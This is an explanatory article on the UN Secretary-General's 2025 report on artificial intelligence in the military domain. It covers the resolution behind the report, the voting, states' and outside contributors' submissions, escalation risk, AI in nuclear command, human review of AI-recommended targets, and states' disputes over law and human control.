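# The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on artificial intelligence in the military domain

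## How the report was ordered, who answered and what the Secretary-General concluded

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, plan supplies, predict equipment failures, detect network intrusions and recommend targets to commanders. For about a decade, diplomats who discussed military AI talked mostly about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have never agreed on a definition. In a report dated 5 June 2025, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, turned to the other uses. The report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (UN document A/80/78), is 151 pages long. In eleven of those pages, he summarizes what governments told him and then gives his own conclusions. Nearly all the rest reprint the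 replies, from 31 member states, the European Union and 18 other contributors.

The General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, ordered the report in December 2024. Its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, handles disarmament and international security. Delegations propose draft resolutions there, debate them and vote. The full Assembly then votes on those the committee approves.

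Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can recommend action to governments on such matters but cannot compel it. Its resolution 79/239 (2024), which has the same title as the report, therefore does not bind states, and the wording reflects this. The Assembly "encourages" states to hold exchanges and "calls upon" them to help developing countries "on a voluntary basis". It also affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to decommissioning, but that law binds states with or without the resolution. In practice, the resolution mostly affects the UN's own staff, because the Secretary-General has to produce a report when the Assembly "requests" one.

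### From the REAIM summits to the UN

The subject came to the Assembly from outside the UN. In February 2023 the Netherlands launched a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Republic of Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, which ended with a "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding list of 20 actions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that 63 countries supported the Blueprint. China, India and Israel attended the summit but declined to support the document. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

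A forum with those gaps could not represent every state, and the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN, where every member state has a seat. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, announced the move to the First Committee in October 2024, in a statement reproduced on the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C* page. He said it was time to bring the discussion to the UN. He thanked a cross-regional group of fifteen states that had worked on the draft with the two sponsors "over the past months", and invited all delegations to further informal consultations the next day. The Korean Mission to the UN's *First resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) presents the resolution as building on the momentum of the Seoul summit.

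The two governments submitted the draft, A/C.1/79/L.43, in mid-October. The version circulated to the UN General Assembly lists 22 sponsors, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. By the day of the committee vote, the Dutch delegate said there were more than 60. No revised version followed, and the Assembly later adopted the October wording unchanged, so any negotiation over the wording took place before the draft was circulated.

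Palayer and Bruun read the resolution as bringing the Blueprint's spirit to the UN, though it notably omits weapons of mass destruction, which the Blueprint covered. The sponsors made a broader case in public. The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) lists the questions it wanted states to address, including who is responsible when AI makes a mistake and how to prevent a new arms race.

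### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the UN's coverage of the meeting, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

Palayer and Bruun summarise Russia's reasons for its vote. Russia argued that the resolution would fragment existing multilateral work, especially the expert talks on LAWS, and would pre-empt any future regulation of military AI. It found key terms unclear and some criteria controversial, with no basis in international law. It also complained that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states, which is the best supported of its objections, given who was invited to REAIM.

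The headline figure hides some finer disagreements. States can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) names Russia, Iran and Israel as the ones that asked here. Iran, Cuba, Mexico, Algeria, Egypt, Argentina, Israel and Russia all took the floor to explain their positions. The committee ended up voting on thirteen paragraphs, some from the preamble (the part of a resolution that gives reasons) and some from the operative part (the numbered paragraphs that say what the Assembly decides or requests). The United Nations record of the voting shows who objected to what:

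| Part of the draft | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, 2nd paragraph | "Responsible application" of military AI | 146–2–8 | Iran, Russia |
| Preamble, 9th paragraph | Safeguards, including human judgment and control over force | 146–2–9 | Iran, Russia |
| Paragraph 1 | International law applies throughout the life cycle | 142–0–15 | None |
| Paragraph 5 | Exchanges on responsible application | 143–2–11 | Iran, Russia |
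| Paragraph 7 | Secretary-General's report on states' views | 144–2–11 | Argentina, Israel |
| Paragraph 8 | Views of organisations, civil society, scientists and industry | 144–1–9 | Russia |
| Whole draft | | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia |

Russia, the resolution's chief opponent, abstained on paragraph 7, which requested the report, and voted against paragraph 8, which let outsiders contribute. Argentina and Israel cast the only two votes against the report, but both then supported the resolution as a whole. India abstained on paragraph 1 and the matching preamble paragraph, which affirm that human rights law, as well as the law of armed conflict, covers military AI, but it also voted for the whole resolution. China and the United States voted for all thirteen paragraphs. All three governments that had attended the Seoul summit without endorsing its Blueprint therefore backed the UN text,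 so moving to the UN did broaden support, though for a milder document.

The General Assembly adopted the AI draft as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. It had earlier dealt with 72 First Committee texts in a single day and postponed five others until its budget committee had looked at them, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The AI draft was very likely one of the five, since the Secretary-General had filed a statement of its budget implications. Palayer and Bruun place the December vote in the First Committee, but the UN General Assembly record puts it in the Assembly's 55th plenary meeting. Russia and North Korea again voted against, and Syria was no longer among the abstainers. Another 27 members did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly roll-call. Those absences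 are enough to explain why the total was lower than in the First Committee, even if no member had changed its position.

### What the Assembly asked for

In paragraph 7 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses to international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It also asked him to submit a "substantive report" to its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, "for further discussion by States". The report was to summarise those views, catalogue existing and emerging normative proposals (suggested rules, principles and standards), and include the views themselves in an annex. In paragraph 8 it also asked him to invite the views of international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross,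 civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly wanted these included in the annex in their original language but did not ask him to summarise them.

The drafters did not explain in paragraph 7 why they steered away from LAWS, but the preamble makes the reason fairly clear. States were already discussing those weapons in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Talks under that treaty had been under way since 2013. The group's current mandate was to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument, with a final report due in 2026. In the preamble, the Assembly called this work "ongoing and valuable" and stressed that the broader discussion should complement it. In den Bosch chaired the expert group and also presented the Dutch-Korean draft, so he presumably did not want one process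 to weaken the other.

A second report on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would also have repeated much of a recent one. Guterres had published a report on those weapons in the summer of 2024 at the Assembly's request, drawing on 58 submissions that covered more than 73 countries. He used it to call for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. He had not yet published a similar report on the wider field of military AI. The most pressing part of that field was probably decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action to a human who then decides. Palayer and Bruun note that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine had shifted discussion towards targeting, planning and intelligence analysis.

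"Specific focus" is looser than an exclusion, though. States remained free to write about autonomous weapons if they wished, and several did.

### Who answered

The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a diplomatic note to all member and observer states on 12 February 2025 and wrote separately to the other groups. It reprinted the replies it received by 11 April. Governments therefore had about two months to respond, which is a short time for a foreign ministry that must agree a text with its defence ministry and perhaps its lawyers.

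Thirty-one states met the deadline, about one in six UN members. Fifteen are European: Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Serbia, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Nine are Asian, counting the Middle East: China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. Five are Latin American: Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru. New Zealand replied from the Pacific, and Egypt is the only African state in the annex. The European Union also sent a reply.

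A state's vote was a poor guide to whether it would reply. Argentina and Israel had opposed the request for a report, but both replied. So did Russia, which had opposed the whole resolution, and Iran, which had abstained. Only eleven of the 22 original sponsors replied individually. Of those that did not, five belong to the EU and could rely on its submission. The other six were Brazil, Canada, Kenya, the Philippines, Türkiye and the United States. The American absence matters most because the United States was the only permanent member of the Security Council not to submit its views for A/80/78, and it later voted against the follow-up resolution.

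The second annex contains the 18 other contributions. Twelve come from civil society, including Stop Killer Robots, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that grew out of the REAIM summits. Three come from researchers, including the UN's own Institute for Disarmament Research. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Microsoft sent one each. Microsoft is the only company, although Guterres observes that the private sector largely drives innovation in the field.

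These gaps are as of 11 April 2025. The Office promised to post later replies on its website in their original language, and UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* page directs readers to its Documents Library for all submissions, including late ones. The printed annex is therefore incomplete, and a state missing from it may still have replied.

### How to read the summary

Sections II to VI of the report summarize only the submissions from states. The views of the Red Cross, the campaigners and Microsoft appear only in the annex, in their own words. Section II gives background, section III covers opportunities and challenges, section IV lists proposed norms, section V lists existing initiatives and section VI covers next steps.

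States put speed first among the opportunities they listed, both in analysing information and in reaching decisions. Several expected AI to make operations more accurate and so spare civilians, and some wanted it to help investigate civilian casualties. Others pointed to clearing unexploded ordnance, search and rescue, monitoring ceasefires and checking whether states keep arms control agreements. Many of the uses were administrative, such as procurement, maintenance and training. States listed more risks than opportunities, from faster escalation to biased data.

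Section V lists many initiatives outside the UN. Besides the REAIM documents, they include a political declaration on responsible military use that the United States launched in 2023, a 2025 Paris declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapons, NATO's AI strategy and a 2025 statement by the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Some governments worried that so many parallel efforts would fragment work on the subject, or that they left out the views of some of the states concerned.

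The summary doesn't name the governments whose views it reports, which makes it harder to work out who said what. It uses phrases such as "several States", "many States", "it was suggested" and "the view was expressed", without defining how many states make "several". A point that one government made can appear next to a point that twenty made, in almost the same wording.

The report's summary includes two points from Argentina's submission, dated the day before the deadline, without attributing them to Argentina. Argentina asked for "a clear distinction" between lethal and non-lethal uses, which appears in paragraph 27 as a suggestion that efforts "should clearly distinguish between lethal and non-lethal uses". It also wanted states to avoid "general or premature regulations" that would limit the independent development of legitimate defensive technologies. In paragraph 46, this becomes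 "the view was also expressed" that states should avoid introducing regulations prematurely. Without the reference to legitimate defensive technologies, the summary's version could apply to any early regulation.

Another government may have written something similar, so the match does not prove that Argentina was the only source. But it shows that readers have to consult the annex to learn who holds a view and with what qualifications. Even in the annex, translation can change a term. In the UN's English translation of the Spanish original, Argentina asks for "significant human control". A separate English version of Argentina's text in the Documents Library uses "meaningful human control", a phrase with a long and contested history in the LAWS debate. A researcher who searched the printed report for that phrase would miss Argentina's use of it.

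### The Secretary-General's own conclusions

Guterres gives his own views only in section VII, paragraphs 55 to 66. The Assembly had not explicitly asked him for recommendations, but he added his own conclusions, as he had in the LAWS report the year before. His verbs vary in strength, and the difference matters more in a UN report than it would in an essay.

Guterres gives little support for much of what he says in this section. He accepts that AI can benefit armies and civilians by making operations more accurate and reducing human error. He says the chief challenge is keeping humans responsible and accountable. He calls the Assembly's affirmation that international law applies "an important baseline", but adds that important questions about how it applies are still open. This limits what the resolution achieved, because states can all agree that the law governs an AI system that recommends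 targets and still disagree about what a commander must check before acting on the recommendation.

The Secretary-General uses his sharpest language in paragraph 58. He writes that reported uses of AI in current conflicts, which he does not name, raise concerns about human control and about fighting in densely populated areas. He calls machines with the power and discretion to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". This is his long-standing position on autonomous weapons. The Assembly had asked him not to focus on those weapons, but he evidently thought he could not discuss AI and the use of force without mentioning them.

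The Secretary-General makes three appeals to governments. He urges all states that possess nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use them, until the weapons are totally eliminated. This appeal does not cover software that informs the decision. He also says that AI "can lower the barrier" to developing or acquiring chemical and biological weapons, whereas the states in his summary had only expressed concern that it might. He urges governments to meet their existing treaty obligations on these weapons and to assess systematically how AI affects the treaties. Finally, he urges them to examine how civilian AI passes into military use, because the technology is so easy to repurpose. These last two requests, for an assessment and an examination, would oblige governments to do little beyond studying the problem.

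The Secretary-General uses a weaker verb, "encourage", for the diplomatic groundwork. He encourages states to consider transparency and confidence-building measures within their own regions, and he thinks regional organisations are well placed to develop them. Through such measures, governments show one another what they are doing to prevent misunderstandings. He also encourages states to deliberate inclusively and constructively, and to look at ways, including training and other support, to ensure that all states can take a meaningful part in UN discussions. He had some reason to raise participation, since his annex includes only one African government.

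The Secretary-General made only one recommendation, in paragraph 66, which the report prints in bold. He recommended that states study the ideas in the report and, at the Assembly's eightieth session, take "concrete steps" towards setting up "a dedicated and inclusive process" to deal comprehensively with military AI and its implications for peace and security. The governments that wrote to him had not agreed that a new process was wanted, so he was taking a side. Still, he asked for much less than he had on lethal autonomous weapons systems, where he called for a treaty by a set date. He had explained a few paragraphs earlier that an inclusive process should be open to every state, with contributions from civil society, scientists and companies. "Dedicated" presumably meant a forum that deals only with military AI, unlike the existing disarmament bodies, where it competes with other items.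 He did not say whether that forum should be a working group or a series of meetings, how long it should last, or whether the states in it could negotiate anything.

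## Escalation, nuclear command and AI advice on targets

Whether military AI needs its own forum depends partly on how dangerous it is and on what armed forces would lose by using less of it. Most of the benefits that states described (paragraphs 7 to 14 of the United Nations report) come from handling more information more quickly. For example, software can pick out AI-generated propaganda or help armed forces coordinate with aid agencies. Several states also thought a clearer picture of events could help calm a conflict.

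States put speed first among the benefits of military AI, but it also leaves less time for decisions, the first concern listed in paragraph 16. The European Union wrote in its reply that speed and scale give armed forces an advantage but can also cause misperceptions, escalate a conflict by accident and make it harder for people to keep control over the use of force. Guterres gives escalation, nuclear command and AI advice on targets only a few lines each. The fuller arguments are in the second annex, particularly in the replies from researchers, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

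### Escalation that nobody intends

Unintended escalation means that a conflict grows wider or more violent although no government decided that it should. In paragraph 17 Guterres names several causes, including miscalculation, speed and technical failure, but he doesn't explain how one leads to another. Put together, the contributors' arguments suggest a sequence like this:

1. An army uses AI to observe, interpret, decide and act faster than its opponent. The opponent speeds up as well, because the slower side expects to lose.
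2. Both sides now have less time to check what they see. A faulty sensor reading, a misread exercise or data that an enemy has tampered with goes uncorrected. Where several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can spread through the rest, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*.
3. One side reacts to the error. The other side sees only the reaction, which looks like an unprovoked attack, and responds in kind.
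4. Leaders who have come to expect this see a risk in waiting, so they need less provocation before they use force.

Researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) describe an extreme case, the "flash war", in a 2025 paper that expands on the institute's reply. In a flash war, two opposing systems react to each other within microseconds, and the crisis intensifies before commanders can negotiate or call a halt. The researchers think AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make this more plausible. They described such agents as "on the horizon" in 2025, and civilian users now rely on them every day. The researchers add that a tool that only advises commanders could also cause escalation, even at a slower pace, if it recommends an overly aggressive course or its user misreads it.

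A government that made such a mistake would presumably try to explain it, but the explanation might not work. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* brings together findings from an Australian National University project, funded by Australia's Department of Defence, on how AI could affect the decision to go to war. One contributor, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, suggests that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. Deeks therefore advises states to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people. Allies could also test their systems against one another, in hostile as well as friendly settings, to see how they interact.

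AI might also calm a crisis. If it helps a government see that troops across the border are going home after an exercise, that government has less reason to mobilise its own. In Erskine's collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes also argue that AI could help leaders recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused that fear. They apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that may have alarmed Soviet leaders. These are thought experiments, though, and Wheeler and Holmes warn that relying too much on data could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

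Whether AI calms or escalates a crisis depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to think or to move sooner, and on how often the software misreads the situation. The software may be unreliable because, according to the ICRC, opponents deceive one another and change their tactics, so the data that trained a system can lose its value soon after fighting begins. Commanders may also be unwilling to pause and think, since they would lose their speed advantage over a rival. The argument that AI calms crises therefore looks stronger for slow work, such as monitoring a ceasefire, than for a crisis that changes by the hour. Neither Guterres nor anyone in the second annex cites a case in which AI started or calmed a confrontation between states, so both sides are arguing from what seems plausible.

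Microsoft, which sells AI and has no obvious interest in exaggerating its dangers, also warned that rapid automated decisions could lower the threshold for conflict. Several proposed remedies would make errors easier to recognise before the other side reacts. The UNIDIR researchers suggest that states notify one another of certain AI-enabled exercises and report near misses. Members of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have discussed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" to reduce miscalculation between autonomous systems.

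The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2025), a group of specialists founded in 2009, calls the supposed need for speed circular, because pursuing speed feeds the arms race that makes it seem necessary. ICRAC also considers the link between faster targeting and winning a war "questionable at best".

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications covers the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. In paragraph 24, Guterres reports that several states were worried about the use of AI in these systems. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, distinguishes two possible uses. Software could make the decision itself, with no person able to stop it, or it could inform a leader's decision, for instance by assessing whether a satellite has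 detected a missile launch.

Nobody in the second annex defends letting software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Secretary-General's appeal would rule that out, but it would not rule out AI that only produces the warning. Some nuclear-armed states have made a somewhat stronger commitment, which Guterres mentions in paragraph 24, to keep humans in control of and involved in actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Even that would not exclude AI from early warning, since a person can be involved in assessing an alarm that software raised.

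Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo, an Italian association of scientists who work on disarmament, argues that checking the warnings from an AI early-warning system may use up the time the software saves. Supporters expect AI to make fewer errors and, by working faster, to give leaders more time. The association replies that the software works with probabilities, so nobody can rule out that it will report an attack that isn't happening. Given the stakes, officers would have to verify each warning, which takes time, particularly when they can't see how the software reached its conclusion and when its developers had mostly simulated data to work with.

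The rarity of real attacks adds to the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes one assessment a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million assessments. With about 526,000 minutes in a year, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. Nuclear attacks are far rarer, so almost every alarm would be false, however accurate the software looked in tests.

A leader who keeps the final say would still have to judge an alarm raised by software, perhaps within minutes and with no independent way to check it. Requiring a human decision is worthwhile because it stops software from launching a weapon by itself, but a person could still launch one because the software was wrong.

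Contributors disagree about whether to keep AI out of nuclear command. Some members of the Global Commission call its use there "a red line that must not be crossed". Zala would allow it in early warning but limit what officials do with the results. For example, they might use an AI-assisted warning to move forces out of danger. He also thinks AI could make a state more confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. A confident state has less need to respond immediately, which gives it time to discover that an alarm is false. The weak point of limiting how officials use warnings is that they would find it hard to keep one from the leader who has to decide.

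Zala thinks a rule that covered only nuclear launch orders would also miss part of the problem. Conventional precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons make nuclear deterrence more fragile, so he wants states to assess AI in those systems too. He would extend the assessments to warning intelligence from allies without nuclear weapons.

It is hard to establish how far any of this has gone. The UNIDIR researchers report that several nuclear-armed states have declared that they don't plan to bring AI into nuclear decision-making, but add that secrecy makes any detailed discussion partly speculative. The General Assembly later took up the subject separately, in resolution 80/23.

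### When a person approves the target

According to the ICRC, decision-support systems are among the most widespread military uses of AI. The software combines data such as satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and phone signals to recommend targets, which a person then approves or rejects. Such a system isn't an autonomous weapon, because no attack happens without that approval. How well the approval works as a safeguard depends on what the person can do to check the recommendation first.

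In an invented example, a reviewer receives 60 proposed targets an hour and has one minute for each. If faster software raises the number to 600, the reviewer has six seconds for each. The formal procedure is the same, since a human still approves every target. But if one proposal in twenty is wrong, the reviewer now has 30 mistakes to catch each hour instead of three. Halving the software's error rate would still leave 15. If a proper check took ten minutes, the army would need 100 reviewers to check all 600 targets in an hour.

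International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, determines what a proper check involves. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take all feasible precautions. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements themselves, using all the information reasonably available, of which the software's output is only one part. It calls someone who attacks based on that output alone a "human rubber stamp".

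Whether a reviewer has enough time also depends on the target and on earlier checks. Several people may have checked a target before it reaches the final reviewer, and six seconds could be enough to reconfirm a warship that analysts identified the day before. It is hardly enough to establish that a man in an apartment block is a fighter and that his neighbours are out. Extra time doesn't guarantee a real check either. People under stress are especially prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The UNIDIR researchers also note the reverse problem, in which users distrust the software and ignore it entirely.

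Governments disagree about what "human control" means, but AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, offers a usable test. It asks whether people can understand what a system does, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that leaves someone responsible. By that standard, the reviewer with six seconds approves targets but doesn't control which ones are chosen. AutoNorms argues that when the human role is reduced to checking boxes, the software in effect operates autonomously.

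A group of academics from Queen Mary University of London, the Asser Institute and two other universities reaches a similar view. They call human control over these systems "frequently superficial" but give no figures. They show that AI can be used at several stages, including when staff identify and rank targets, compare ways of striking them and carry out the attack. The reviewer at the end may therefore be choosing among options that software has already narrowed.

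UNRIC's information page *A debate moves from fiction to reality* reports that Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that humans must "always retain authority over life-and-death decisions". A reviewer who has six seconds to assess a target suggested by AI retains that authority but has almost no basis for using it.

Campaigners say that something like the invented example has already happened. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial intelligence* cites reports by +972 Magazine and Human Rights Watch on Israel's use of AI in Gaza. According to the campaign, people there approved large numbers of suggested human targets quickly and with minimal scrutiny. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, names two of the reported systems, Lavender and Gospel, in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the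 military domain*. It also notes that outsiders know little about how often reviewers reject a recommendation.

The rejection rate would help, but it would be ambiguous by itself, because a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. A better measure would be how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch, but no contributor had such data.

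Decision support could also protect civilians. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians a strike might harm, and commanders weigh the estimate with other information. The ICRC suggests tools that would recognise groups of civilians, or emblems that indicate protected status, and alert troops to them. In a separate explainer, however, the ICRC says that military AI technologies often increase the risks to civilians.

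### What the outside contributors wanted

Contributors who described similar dangers made very different requests, largely because they disagreed about whether anyone can fix hurried approval. Project Ploughshares thinks rules and training could make reviewers engage properly with what they approve. ICRAC thinks faster and larger-scale targeting makes human judgement "impossible or, de facto, meaningless", in which case training would achieve little. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) rejects military AI altogether. WILPF (2025) lists bias, loss of privacy, environmental damage and war profiteering among its concerns, and in the annex it argues that governance cannot withstand the profits and power at stake.

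| Contributor | Would it allow AI to advise on the use of force? | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, if people make the legal judgements | Legal reviews, testing and limits on use; a treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Erskine (Australian National University project) | Yes, if human experts decide | A ban on automating the decision to go to war; regulation of advisory AI too |
| UNIDIR | Yes, with safeguards | A UN process to develop principles and confidence-building measures |
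| Microsoft | Yes, with human review | International norms and risk-based regulation |
| Project Ploughshares | Yes, with genuine human engagement | Norms, regulation, training and export controls |
| African Commission | Only in line with human rights and humanitarian law | Transparency, redress for victims and shared expertise |
| Stop Killer Robots | Not in the ways reported from Gaza | A treaty on autonomous weapons, plus other legal instruments |
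| ICRAC | Not for targeting that breaks international law | The same measures as Stop Killer Robots |
| WILPF | No | A global ban on military AI |

Microsoft and WILPF are the furthest apart. Microsoft wants clear international norms, with monitoring "where appropriate", but asks governments to avoid "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements". It describes its cybersecurity products and doesn't mention sales to armed forces. Another contributor to the same annex, the International Humanitarian Law and Youth Initiative, alleges that Microsoft's services have helped Israel's military. Microsoft may therefore be commenting on regulation as a military supplier.

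UNIDIR also has backers with a stake in the subject. The programme that produced its 2025 paper receives support from Microsoft and several governments, including the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea, which sponsored the resolution. The researchers recommend starting with shared principles and possibly turning them into voluntary norms later. They add that states could still negotiate binding rules for particular uses.

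The African Charter gives all peoples a right to peace and security. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, concludes that governments must therefore actively prevent harm from military AI as well as refrain from aggression. The Commission is also concerned about the mining of cobalt, lithium and rare earths, which the technology needs, because competition over Africa's minerals already fuels conflict. It also wants redress for victims when something goes wrong.

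The Commission is concerned that new military technology can harm countries that have none. It cites an Islamic State group's use of armed drones in West Africa and GPS jamming that affected flights in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Neither example clearly involves AI, but the Commission uses them to argue that African governments need technical expertise and infrastructure before they can regulate such technology effectively. It does not address how long an officer should have to review a target.

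## Where governments' submissions disagree

Governments were writing about rules that their own armed forces might have to follow, and they were more guarded than the outside contributors. Most of the 31 states in the United Nations annex wanted people to stay responsible for what military AI does. They disagreed about what to call acceptable use, whether existing law is enough, how much control a person must have, and who should write any new rules.

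The annex has no submission from the United States, but UNODA's Documents Library holds one. It opens with a call for a "realistic appraisal" of opportunities and challenges, a phrase that almost any side in these disputes could use. In the annex, Israel, the United Kingdom and others describe the 2023 political declaration on responsible use as US-led, which shows that the United States had backed the idea.

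### "Responsible application"

"Responsible application" is the General Assembly's phrase for military AI that armed forces use lawfully and with safeguards. Its supporters break it down into duties that an inspector could check. Singapore's national principles, announced in 2021, require each system to have a well-defined purpose and make developers and users responsible for the outcome. They also call for testing that fits the intended use and protection against hostile tampering. Spain wants armed forces to assess every system outside the setting in which developers trained it. The Netherlands adds that soldiers should know a system's limits before using it. The main argument for the phrase is that states can act on all of these duties without waiting for a treaty.

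Three governments objected to the concept of "responsible" military AI. Russia wrote that Western countries promote the concept, that it rests on "highly controversial criteria" unknown to international law, and that it lacks consensus. Iran called the phrase too abstract and open to politicised readings, and proposed "peaceful application" instead. Mexico feared that the word "responsible" could be read as tacit approval of autonomous military AI, and insisted on tying it to legality and accountability.

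Russia is right that there is no consensus, but the phrase's supporters are not all "Western". Chile, India, Pakistan and Peru all used "responsible" approvingly, and China called for "a prudent and responsible approach". For China, that meant the major powers should not seek "absolute military superiority" through AI. Germany, which also supports responsible use, wrote that its armed forces were looking at AI partly to gain superiority in information and decision-making. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since China objected only to absolute superiority, but "responsible" evidently has a broad meaning. Even the Republic of Korea, which co-sponsored the resolution, wrote that states still lack a shared understanding of what responsible military AI is.

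Iran's worry about politics also has some basis. Lithuania warned against excessive restrictions, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints", which applies a standard for using machines to governments themselves. But "peaceful application" would be no more precise, because Iran accepts that armed forces can use AI peacefully and doesn't say whether software that helps to repel an invasion would qualify.

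The two sides disagree over the word but want many of the same safeguards. Russia's list of ways to reduce risk includes realistic testing, trained operators, protection against unauthorised access and an emergency stop. States would probably find it easier to agree on a list like this than on what to call it.

### Whether existing law is enough

Unlike international humanitarian law, human rights law protects people in peacetime as well as in war, and it covers matters such as privacy and discrimination. In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly affirmed that both bodies of law apply to military AI, but only to "matters governed by" international law. A government can therefore accept that affirmation without accepting that human rights law covers an air strike.

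Russia argued most firmly that existing law is enough. It saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions or for updating the law, and wanted states to address concerns by applying the current rules in good faith. India supports some regulation of military AI, but it made the best point on Russia's side when it said that the principles of humanitarian law cover all means of warfare, "past, present and future". A commander who can't tell if a building holds fighters or civilians has the same duties whether the doubt comes from an old map or faulty software.

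Critics replied that those duties assume a person is exercising judgement. Pakistan wrote that commanders might blame the AI when something goes wrong, which would complicate war crimes investigations. Serbia complained that no explicit rules establish who is responsible for what AI does.

Switzerland described how developers could build a permissive reading of the law, such as a broad definition of a lawful target, into software. An officer who held that view would affect only the decisions he handled, but software could apply it throughout a campaign. Civilians would then lose protection even though no government had changed a rule.

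That danger doesn't by itself show that states need a treaty, and Switzerland left the question open. As a remedy within existing law, France proposed that governments adapt their legal reviews of weapons to AI and repeat them when new components might significantly change a weapon's effects. Reviewers could then catch a permissive definition of a target, unless they accepted it themselves.

Iran took the opposite position from Russia, although both had refused to support the 2024 resolution. Iran's submission called it "premature" to assert that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies fully to AI, and suggested that the law might have to change. Until states agreed on new rules, an army could use this position to argue that some of the old ones didn't bind it.

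The Netherlands, the Republic of Korea, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, El Salvador and the European Union all said that human rights law applies to military AI. China wanted military AI to respect human rights, but humanitarian law was the only body of law it named. Egypt, India, Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Kingdom discussed humanitarian law without mentioning human rights law. Singapore and the United Kingdom had sponsored the resolution that affirms both, so the omission isn't necessarily a rejection. India's omission may mean more, because it had abstained on the paragraph containing that affirmation.

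Russia and Indonesia disagreed about the role of broad moral principles in regulating military AI. Russia wrote that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights cannot by themselves justify restricting a weapon. Indonesia wrote that where no specific law regulates military AI, the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience govern its use. Both were drawing on the Martens clause, which diplomats first put into a treaty on the laws of war in 1899 to cover cases the treaty had missed.

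The choice between humanitarian law and human rights law matters most away from the battlefield. Human rights law covers an army's cameras on a peaceful border, which humanitarian law hardly does. Mexico accepted that AI could improve border surveillance, but warned against automated decisions that perpetuate discrimination.

### How much control a person needs

Mexico, Norway and Peru asked for "meaningful human control", while the Netherlands and Switzerland preferred "context-appropriate" control and judgement. Both terms come from the talks on LAWS. Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin explained in 2026 that "meaningful" control implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person. The chair of the LAWS expert group introduced "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, and most states endorsed it in 2025, though India and Israel had reservations. States also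 disagreed about whether humanitarian law already requires such control; Austria and Pakistan believe it does.

The word "meaningful" is attractive because it sets a minimum that hurried approval of AI-suggested targets would not meet. Peru wanted this standard applied to every decision involving force, and Mexico wanted it from the design stage onwards.

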